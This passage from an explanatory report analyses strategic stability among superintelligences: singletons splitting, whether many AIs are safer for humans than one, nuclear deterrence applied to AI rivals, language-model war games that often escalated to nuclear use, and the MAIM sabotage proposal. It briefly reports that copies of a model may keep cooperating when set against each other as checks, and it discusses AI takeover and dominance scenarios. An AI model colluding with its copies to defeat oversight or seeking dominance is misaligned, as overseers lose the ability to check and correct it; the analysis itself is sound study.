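A dominant superintelligence could also do without central command. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that each expedition could carry the same goals, with error correction to preserve them and a procedure agreed in advance for settling differences. The colonies would not need orders because they would already want to do what the centre would have ordered. Keeping those goals stable would matter much more, however, because the centre could do little about a mistake it discovered thousands of years late.

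### When one actor has become several

Distance alone does not turn one actor into several. *AGIs as collectives* predicts strong incentives to copy any AGI to do more work, so a superintelligence would probably consist of many copies even on Earth. Those copies might be able to act together without communicating. *The Pando Problem* suggests that a model trained to divide work among instances of itself may come to expect cooperation from similar models and keep cooperating even when people set the instances against each other as checks.

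A spread-out singleton has in effect become several actors when its parts want different things and none can overrule the rest. If a colony wants independence but the centre can still replace its government, the singleton is still one actor, with a rebellious province. If no part can overrule the others but all still want the same outcome, they remain one actor for most purposes, because none has a reason to attack another.

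The parts of a singleton may not know whether they still share the same goals. A colony 100 light years away can declare its loyalty, but the message will be a century old when it arrives, and a disloyal colony would send the same one. This is Fearon's problem of private information inside what used to be a single actor. The centre might attack a loyal colony by mistake, and a loyal colony might arm itself in case of such an attack. Suspicion could therefore break up a singleton before its goals had drifted very far.

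The break-up might also be permanent. Finnveden and colleagues count it as a form of lock-in if independent groups settle space in so many directions that no one can ever coordinate them again. A singleton that foresaw this would have to decide whether the resources of distant stars were worth the risk of creating rivals.

### What dominance would mean for humans

Humans would have to live with a singleton's goals for as long as it lasted. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the danger by supposing that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one superintelligence defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If many superintelligences survive, about 10% of them will be allies of humanity. The two philosophers tentatively think humans would be safer in the second case.

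The expected share of power in friendly hands is 10% with one AI or many. Many AIs would give humans' allies a near-certain small share instead of a small chance of all the power, which helps only if the small share is better for humans. Let f be the chance that humans do well when a tenth of the AIs are on their side. Many AIs are better than one if f is greater than 0.1. This is plausible, because keeping every human alive and comfortable would take a tiny fraction of a superintelligent economy, though the allies would have to be able to hold on to that fraction.

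A friendly minority of AIs may not be able to protect humans, because the other 90% could join forces and take what the friendly AIs have. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. Wu suggests that even unfriendly AIs might block a rival's attempt to exterminate humanity if they thought the rival would gain more from it than they would. That protection would last only while the fate of humans affected the balance of power between AIs. If humans held nothing that mattered to any AI, only the friendly AIs would have a reason to defend them.

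The draws are also unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar methods and copy one another, so a mistake in one AI's training may appear in all of them. Suppose there is a probability r that all the AIs share a single draw. The chance of a good outcome with many AIs is then

0.1r + (1 − r)f

If f is 0.3 and r is 0.8, this comes to 0.14. Correlation reduces the advantage of having many AIs, but it cannot by itself make having many AIs worse than having one.

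War between the AIs could make having many superintelligences worse for humanity than having a singleton, which would have nobody left to fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans might die as bystanders in such a war. With independent draws and f at 0.3, many AIs remain the better option unless the chance of a war that wipes out humanity is above two thirds. With the correlated draws, a 30% chance of such a war is enough to lower the figure for many AIs from 0.14 to just under 0.10. The case for many superintelligences therefore depends heavily on whether they can avoid war with each other.

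The singleton might be a human dictator with obedient AI, which would not necessarily be safer. *Persistent Path-Dependence* warns that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view. The regime might not need secret police, since it could design later generations to approve of it.

The thought experiment also gives every AI the same 10% chance, which may make dominance look worse than it is. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution without competitors could use slow and expensive methods to align its AI, because it could forbid everyone else from deploying anything faster. If these methods raised the chance of good values to 40%, a single draw would be better for humans than the mixed population with f at 0.3. But an actor in a close race would risk losing if it used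 them before it had won, and by then the AI it used to win may already have the wrong goals.

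## Mutual assured destruction between superintelligences

Wenger argues in *A Dark Forest of ASIs* that if no superintelligence can win outright, fear of retaliation may keep the peace. According to Wenger, nuclear war became suicidal because the secrets of the bomb leaked to Russia, giving a second power the means to strike back. A superintelligence that tried to dominate would likewise have to expect the others to attack it. Wenger suggests that each might even stay small and inconspicuous, since gathering a lot of resources would reveal it.

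In the 1950s, many people were similarly confident that once both sides had nuclear weapons, each would be too frightened to start a war. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disagreed, arguing that deterrence would take hard and continuing work, because a country deters an attack only if it can still strike back afterwards.

### What nuclear deterrence requires

A large arsenal may be useless for retaliation if an enemy can destroy it on the ground. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that if that enemy attacked, each bomber would have about a one in a million chance of surviving, even in a strong shelter far from the other nine.

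The weapons must also do more than survive. They must be affordable and safe to keep in peacetime. After an attack, someone must decide to retaliate and get the order through, and the weapons must then reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences and destroy targets that may be in shelters. A submarine is good at surviving, but the enemy may jam its communications or destroy the headquarters that would send the order. If a weapon has a 90% chance of getting past each of the five wartime obstacles, including survival, it has only a 59% chance of getting past them all.

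Contrary to the usual case for disarmament, two large arsenals may be safer than two small ones, because a large arsenal is harder to reduce to the minimum needed for retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a country needs ten surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 20 missiles, an attacker can expect to reduce them to ten by firing 20. If it has 40, the attacker must fire 80, and if it has 80, the attacker must fire 240.

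The attacker must also believe that its victim would retaliate. It may doubt this, because retaliation can no longer prevent the attack. One answer is what Schelling called a threat that leaves something to chance. A country that could never credibly threaten to start an all-out war can still take steps that might lead to one, exposing its rival to a risk that neither fully controls.

The victim must know whom to punish (attribution), and each side must make clear what would provoke it to retaliate. False alarms must be rare, since a country that retaliates against an imaginary attack starts a war. The attacker must also have something it would hate to lose, which in the Cold War was mainly its cities.

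### Why missile defence can make war more likely

Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, and each builds a shield that can stop ten. Neither shield would help much against all 100. But if one country strikes first and destroys 90 of its rival's missiles, its shield can stop the remaining ten. The shield is most useful to the side that attacks first, so each country has reason to see the other's shield as preparation for a first strike.

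The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this danger through the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. It allowed each country to defend only two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each, and the two countries later reduced this to one site. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the treaty as evidence that mutual deterrence has to be deliberately maintained, because the two rivals had to agree to stay vulnerable.

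A precaution that looks harmless could cause the same alarm. If a superintelligence moved all its data centres deep underground, its rivals would be less able to retaliate against it, so it would have less to fear from attacking them.

### How confident an attacker must be

The attack inequality shows how much retaliation can deter. Suppose that sole control is worth 100 to an actor and peace is worth 50, while retaliation would cost it 1,000 and the attack itself 5. An attack then pays only if the chance of disarming the rival is above

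(50 + 1,000 + 5) / (100 + 1,000) = 95.9%

That requirement is hard to meet when the rival has spread out its weapons. If the rival has ten submarines and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one, the attacker's chance of destroying all ten is only 35%. To reach 95.9% overall, it would need about a 99.6% chance against each submarine.

The requirement falls if the actor fears an attack itself. Suppose it believes that, if it waits, there is a 10% chance that its rival will strike first and cost it 1,000. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −55, and the threshold becomes

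(−55 + 1,000 + 5) / (100 + 1,000) = 86.4%

An actor with a 99% chance of destroying each of the ten submarines has about a 90% chance of destroying them all. It would hold back in calm times, but it would strike if it thought there was at least a 10% chance of being attacked.

The rival can make the same calculation. Even if neither side wants a war, a rival that sees the actor is nervous, and therefore more likely to attack, becomes more nervous too, which gives the actor further reason to worry. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become victims of this "multiplier" effect. Suppose each side starts with a 10% fear, and every extra percentage point of fear on one side adds half a point on the other. Both fears settle at 20%, and the threshold falls to 76.8%. If every extra point adds 0.8 of a point, the fears settle at 50%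 and the threshold falls to 48.2%.

Course notes titled *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War* give a simple index of the danger:

(D₁ − D₂) × (d₁ − d₂)

D₁ is the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, and D₂ is the damage it could still do after absorbing a Soviet strike. The lower-case letters stand for the same quantities with the countries reversed. Each bracket measures what one country loses by letting the other strike first. If either loss is zero, so is the index. The index therefore measures the fear of being struck first, rather than the gain from attacking. It is zero when only one country has the bomb, even if that country has a great deal to gain from using it.

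Secure retaliatory forces are the best protection against this kind of panic. If an attacker has only a 35% chance of disarming its rival, neither side gains by striking first, even when each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is about to attack.

### Whether superintelligences would have enough to lose

A superintelligence with backups in many places would be very hard to kill. Shelters gave human populations a weaker form of the same protection. Wohlstetter estimated that killing half the people in a city of 900,000 would take five half-megaton weapons if the city were unprotected, about 60 if it had strong shelters, and perhaps more than a thousand if it had deep rock shelters. Backups are easier to shelter than people because they need far less room and can be stored for centuries without food.

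Retaliation would therefore have to threaten something that a superintelligence could not simply copy, such as its power stations and chip factories, or a project it cared about. This threat may not be enough to deter an attack, since a very patient superintelligence might accept spending fifty years on repairs. If having to rebuild everything counted as a loss of 20 on the scale used above, the superintelligence would attack whenever its chance of success was better than 62.5%.

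The loss would be much larger if other actors took the attacker's territory while it was rebuilding. A superintelligence that survived only as a file in a bunker could not take its territory back. So third parties could strengthen deterrence, as long as they could exploit the attacker's weakness.

Backups also help the victim, because an actor that can restore itself after an attack may still be able to plan its retaliation. But it can't retaliate unless its weapons survive too.

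An actor's goals affect how much retaliation matters to it. If it values sole control at 10,000 and peace at 5,000, a loss of 1,000 from retaliation is fairly minor, and its threshold for attacking is only 54.6%. That is slightly lower than the original actor's threshold of 55% with no retaliation.

Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If Soviet leaders expected fewer deaths in a nuclear war, and feared an American attack or a revolt spreading through their satellite states, they might have judged a surprise attack to be the smaller risk. It is harder to judge what losses a superintelligence would find unbearable, because its rivals may not know what it wants.

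### Speed, secrecy and retaliation

Nuclear strategists worried about short warning times even when the threat came from bombers. American bombers could take off on an alarm and would turn back unless they received an order to continue. As Wohlstetter noted, nobody could reliably recall a missile, so a decision to launch one had to wait for much clearer evidence. A cyberattack might leave only seconds of warning.

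Superintelligences would also think faster, so they could examine an alarm far faster than a human general could. Some checks would still be slow, because an actor might have to move a satellite, inspect a damaged building or wait for its rival to answer a message. Suppose that real attacks come once a century and false alarms once every thousand days. There would then be about 36 false alarms for every real attack, and an actor that had no time to investigate and always struck back would probably start a war within a few years.

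Software can add to the danger by turning people's fears into numbers. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a Soviet computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The paper links bias in this system to the scare of 1983, when Soviet commanders raised the readiness of their nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

An actor with well-protected weapons can wait to see whether an attack is real before retaliating. One that doubts its weapons would survive might instead automate its response, as the Soviet Union did with Dead Hand, a system designed to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the country's leadership. An automatic response is believable because nobody has to decide to carry out a pointless act of revenge, but it also removes the last person who might notice a mistake. Superintelligences might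 have better ways to make their threats believable, including code that a rival could inspect, though they would still need to avoid acting on false information.

Deterrence is weaker if an attacker can hide its identity. If the victim has only a 10% chance of identifying the attacker, the expected loss from retaliation falls from 1,000 to 100 and the threshold falls from 95.9% to 77.5%. The culprit is usually obvious when there are only two actors, but if there are ten, one might attack a second and leave evidence pointing to a third. The inconspicuous superintelligences that Wenger imagines would be especially hard to identify. They would also find it hard to deter anyone, since an actor cannot fear retaliation from a rival it does not know about.

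New weapons create a different problem, because an actor may lose its ability to retaliate without realising it. The physicist P. M. S. Blackett wrote in 1956 that it was fairly safe to disregard secret inventions. A few pages later he called it unlikely that the Americans had made a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. They had made one, and Wohlstetter observed that this invalidated Blackett's calculations. A superintelligence might make such discoveries every month. Equally capable rivals would know this and might keep several unrelated kinds of weapon, so that no single invention could disarm them.

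### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The closest real-world test of these arguments is whether advanced AI threatens existing nuclear forces. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined how AI might help an attacker find and destroy all of a rival's weapons, cut communications between the rival's leaders and its forces, or intercept the missiles the rival launched in return. Both think each of these would remain very difficult.

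Submarines are probably the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, and the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the other side could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. The attacker would also have to find every submarine at the same time, because just one may carry as many as 200 warheads. Stefanick (2025) concludes that hunting American missile submarines would require enormous spending with a highly uncertain result.

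In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez reviewed quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics as ways to detect submarines. The only real improvement, a gradual one, came from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise. Sanchez found no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are currently hard to find.

AI is better suited to looking for missile launchers on roads, because governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can examine. But the launchers' owner can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive faster, all of which are cheap and do not require equally good AI. Communications may be more vulnerable, since nobody knows whether AI will help hackers more than defenders. Even so, the American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and an attacker could not rehearse against the real network without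 revealing itself. British submarines also carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, disagrees, arguing that the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly a matter of money. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins. But AI could design weapons and do most of the office work involved in making them. Pimpale expects this could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, so that the leader in AI could afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in space while its rivals still paid the old prices.

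Pimpale's own figures make a saving of this size look difficult. Two rocket companies spent 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration, and the remaining 31–51% on production and launches. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to cut production and launch costs by roughly 70–80%. This is possible, since some of those costs are also for brainwork, such as testing. But even a tenfold reduction would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's example of a $100,000 interceptor requires a hundredfold reduction.

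The two sides also disagree about the physics of detecting submarines. Pimpale relies partly on satellites that detect submarines' wakes or look for them with lasers, but Sanchez does not expect space-based sensors to help much. If Sanchez is right, cheaper satellites would not make submarines much easier to find.

Part of the dispute is about how complete a first strike must be. Many academics think a country would gain little by destroying 90% of a large arsenal, because the other 10% could still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated limiting the damage as worthwhile, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This is a disagreement about L. A leader who accepted the second view might attack with less confidence of success than a leader who regarded any nuclear retaliation as ruin.

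Speed could matter more than cost, because deterrent forces change slowly. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade. If AI produced ten years of military research in one year, the defender might not have time to respond. Winter-Levy adds that rivals could see a new network of ocean sensors but might not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyses existing data. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* therefore concludes that nuclear weapons would only give a country without comparable AI more time.

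AI may make war more likely even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. GovExec (2018) reported a RAND warning that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles might make a country feel less secure. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), nuclear powers that fear losing their weapons will move closer to hair-trigger alert and have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. Winter-Levy expects some countries to protect their forces by authorizing lower-ranking officers to launch, which also makes an accident more likely.

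These analyses give good reason to doubt that near-term AI will disarm a major nuclear power. They don't show whether a superintelligence could, since it might develop unfamiliar kinds of sensor and would not have to wait for a human bureaucracy to approve its plans. They also consider attacks on a country that may have much weaker AI, whereas two equally capable superintelligences could get better at hiding as quickly as they got better at searching.

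### Nuclear crises played by language models

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations in war games. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games over 329 turns as leaders of two nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's move. It then announced what it would do and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

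At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The rules explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model could win by launching an all-out nuclear strike if its rival did not launch one on the same turn. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect the score, so L in the attack inequality was very small. A model that understood the rules might reasonably have escalated even if it would not be warlike in other circumstances.

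The effect of deadlines is harder to dismiss. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time. On a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175, well below the use of nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, its median peak rose to 900 and it won 75% of the time. The two groups of games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not account for the whole change. Still, an actor that had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 was safe and not expected it to be very aggressive in the others. Gemini made this mistake twice, predicting restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

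In Payne's games, a nuclear-level action also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that took it knew the escalation was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe action short of total war.

Jensen and colleagues tested models without an opponent or a score. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and eight models each answered every version of each scenario five times, producing about 380,000 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to recommend one of five actions, ranging from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8–22%.

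Models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A rival would find it hard to predict an adviser whose answers vary like this. On average, models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%). Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies.

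The results differ less than they appear to, because small risks add up over many decisions. The games in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, so the two players together made some 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 47% of games. The score and the opponent probably explain the rest of the difference.

Neither study can show how superintelligences would behave. The models were far less capable, and they played human leaders in situations drawn from the literature on human wars. They also had no resources or projects of their own to lose. The experiments do show that good strategic reasoning does not reliably produce restraint, which is a reason not to assume intelligence alone would make deterrence work.

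### How the risk grows with time and numbers

A balance of terror has to prevent war every year. Suppose each pair of actors has a constant 1% chance of going to war each year, independent of the other pairs. With two actors, the chance that a war has occurred reaches 50% after about 69 years. Adding more actors shortens this time greatly, because the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2 for n actors, grows much faster than the number of actors.

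| Actors | Pairs | Chance of a war in one year | Years until the chance of a war reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1% | 69 |
| 3 | 3 | 3% | 23 |
| 5 | 10 | 10% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 45 | 36% | 1.5 |

The 1% annual risk is only an illustration, but the history of nuclear weapons does not rule it out, since two actors facing that risk would have a 45% chance of going 80 years without a war. Payne makes a similar point about the norm against using nuclear weapons, which may seem stronger than it is because the worst crises either never happened or ended well.

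Treating each pair's risk of conflict as independent probably exaggerates the danger of having many actors. Some pairs would have little to fight about, and an actor that attacked one of nine rivals might have to face the other eight. Alliances could divide ten actors into two blocs, leaving only one important pair, but a war between the blocs would involve everyone. A shared flaw in the actors' warning systems could also set off many conflicts at once.

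Two actors would have to keep the annual risk of war below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of avoiding it for a million years. As with a singleton's hold on power, the prospects are better if the risk keeps falling. If a 1% annual risk halved every 20 years, the total chance of war over all future time would be only about 25%. To keep the risk falling, the actors would have to fix the causes of false alarms and close calls faster than new weapons created others.

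## Threats of sabotage before superintelligence exists

Two superintelligences can deter each other only once both exist. The years before then may be more dangerous, because a state that expects a rival to build one first has a reason to attack while it still can. Suppose Chinese leaders believe that an American company will build a superintelligence next year. An American promise to use it peacefully would face an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect that such a promise would not reassure states such as Russia.

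A rough formula shows when sabotage is tempting. A threatened state gains by sabotaging its rival's project if

rkD > c

Here r is the chance that the rival will gain dominance if nobody interferes, k is the fraction of that chance that sabotage would remove, D is the loss from living under the rival's dominance, and c is the expected loss from sabotage, including the risk of war. Suppose D is 100, and sabotage would halve the rival's chance of dominance but carry a 2% risk of a war with a loss of 1,000. Then c is 20. If the state puts the rival's chance of dominance at 30%, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 15, so the state holds back. If the state raises its estimate to 60%, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of 30, so the state attacks, although the rival may have done nothing new.

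Crisis exercises at RAND suggest that people do reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who saw an advantage in being first to AGI wanted a more aggressive response.

### The proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this temptation into a form of deterrence. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They could do this in ways ranging from secretly interfering with a model's training to physically damaging a data centre.

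Rivals would have a motive to sabotage a state's bid for superintelligence because the state could subjugate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and might endanger everyone, including its own allies, if it lost control.

Rivals would also have the means to sabotage a frontier AI project. Frontier AI takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies guard their secrets poorly against a determined government, and that a powerful state could hold up supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but the work would be slow and would use money that it could otherwise spend on better models, as its competitors would be doing. In a close race, it might have to choose between protecting itself from sabotage and staying ahead.

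The three proponents call MAIM the default because it needs no treaty. Intelligence agencies and military hackers already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. Keeping the arrangement stable would take deliberate work. Governments would need to agree on a ladder of escalation, so that a small act of sabotage did not look like the start of a war, and to keep discussing which projects would provoke an attack. They would build large data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps with the help of AI. They would also have to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals suspected a bid for dominance.

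By the same reasoning, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which one country would seek a monopoly on superintelligence. Nobody could hide a data centre of the necessary size, and rivals would try to steal from it or disable it before it produced a superintelligence.

### How the threat differs from nuclear retaliation

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), an attacker risks its whole society, while under MAIM it risks only a project. In the attack inequality, MAD raises L, the loss from retaliation, while MAIM lowers p, the chance that a bid for dominance succeeds. A government should find it easier to order sabotage than to kill millions of people, but sabotage is also less frightening. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND pointed out that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having rivals wreck it. It might therefore go ahead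 and risk sabotage. If a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, it is worth trying unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that refused to stop. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals reserved their most severe threats for the most dangerous methods. If it continued despite repeated warnings, its rivals would at least know its intentions.

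Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come before a rival had finished building a superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say that MAIM therefore depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, since sabotage ruins a training run whoever carries it out. That is true of the project itself, but the victim may want revenge, and if it has several rivals it may punish the wrong one. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, unlike the states most likely to build a superintelligence.

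Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAD depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, whereas under MAIM a first strike would be the normal way to enforce the rules.

MAIM also needs a line that a rival can be seen to cross. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has exploded, but a bid for AI dominance may look much like ordinary research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research and development entirely by itself.

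### Whether states would carry out the threat

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues doubt that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a conventional attack on a few of them would strike a nuclear power's territory and might provoke nuclear retaliation. The leading state might also finish its superintelligence before anyone struck and use it to block any attack.

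Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself. They argue that states that fear subjugation will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has written rules for it, and that rules would make them less likely to misread one another. Rehman and colleagues called the threat "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say the description better fits the state seeking total dominance. They expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930.

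This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does less to make the threat believable. A threat to hack a rival's data centre is believable, but minor sabotage would probably cause only short delays, which a state that expected to finish within months could tolerate. A government would be most afraid to order the attacks that could stop a project for years.

### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

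AI may take over research gradually, so an intelligence recursion may have no clear starting point. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same estimate from satellite images and stolen documents.

A state that waits for better evidence may wait too long. Suppose its rival has a 20% chance of gaining dominance this year and a 60% chance next year, and sabotage would halve the chance in either year. The year after, the chance is 90%, but the rival's AI defends its data centres so well that sabotage would remove only a tenth of the danger. With D at 100, sabotage is worth 10 this year, 30 next year and 9 the year after. If its drawbacks amount to 20, attacking is worthwhile only next year, and the state has to recognise this from outside the rival's programme. Mazarr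 and colleagues feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it would take months to years. If it turned out to be faster, states with good inspections could agree on an earlier line. This would leave more time to respond, but more harmless projects would cross the line.

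Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a vague red line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an attacker knows when it is about to black out a country, while a company that automates one more part of its research may not realize that it is alarming a foreign government.

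Better software could also make the target smaller. If the computing power needed for a given result fell by two thirds every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years, few enough to fit in an ordinary-looking building. The leader would probably still want a large site, since it could do more with 100,000 chips than with 1,200, and AI researchers need a lot of computing power for experiments. But a state that lost its largest data centre to sabotage could carry on at smaller ones with everything it had already learned.

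### Protecting data centres instead of threatening them

Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr accepts that promises would not be enough, so the United States would also watch its rivals closely and avoid falling far behind in AI. Above all, it would protect itself by hiding, dispersing and duplicating parts of its AI infrastructure and by preparing the public and essential services for attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience, inspired by the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

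This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which deliberately keeps data centres vulnerable. The disagreement is mostly about how suddenly superintelligence could arrive. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing before many discoveries are useful. In that case, a well-protected data centre would be no great threat. But if a state could leap ahead within months, a data centre that nobody could disrupt would give it the security it needed to do so.

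The recent acceleration in AI gives some support to each side. It has been uneven, as Mazarr would expect, but much of it probably comes from AI doing research, the process that Hendrycks and Khoja fear. Mazarr allows that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change the situation.

### When a halt would be in each state's own interest

States would have less need for sabotage if they preferred to stop developing superintelligence. Critics of a moratorium usually argue that each state would do better to keep going whatever its rival did. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a game between two states to work out when this is true.

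Each state chooses whether to race or pause. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A winner that paused runs no risk of disaster, but one that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, in which case both states lose C. Unlike an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, this one lets C be greater than 1, so a disaster can matter more than winning.

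Take two evenly matched states with W at 1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, so a pause is worth 0.5. If one of them secretly races, its chance rises to 82% in the authors' main example, and racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6, and neither state would then break a mutual pause. A state would pause even while its rival raced only if C were much larger, above about 8.9.

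In general, a state will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and will pause against a racing rival if

C ≥ qsW(e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

In these formulas, s is the chance that a state that races and wins avoids catastrophe (0.85 in the example), and q is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and equals (1 − s)/σ. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it acts as luck, because the outcome depends less on racing or on being ahead as σ grows.

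These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds". The evenly matched states are in the Preemption world when C is below 1.6, and both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, where each state pauses or races, whichever it expects the other to do. Above 8.9 they are in the Safe Harmony world, and both pause.

The remaining world, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway and has more to fear from a catastrophe. The follower races because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

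A smaller prize or more luck makes a pause easier to keep, as the formulas show for evenly matched states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Luck (σ) | A mutual pause holds if C is above | Each state pauses even if the other races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Most people would probably consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If governments still race, they may think the risk is well below 15%, or they may not trust each other to stop. At a 5% risk, the threshold for a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. This is fairly weak evidence of what leaders would give up to avoid a catastrophe, because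 signing a declaration requires little sacrifice and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

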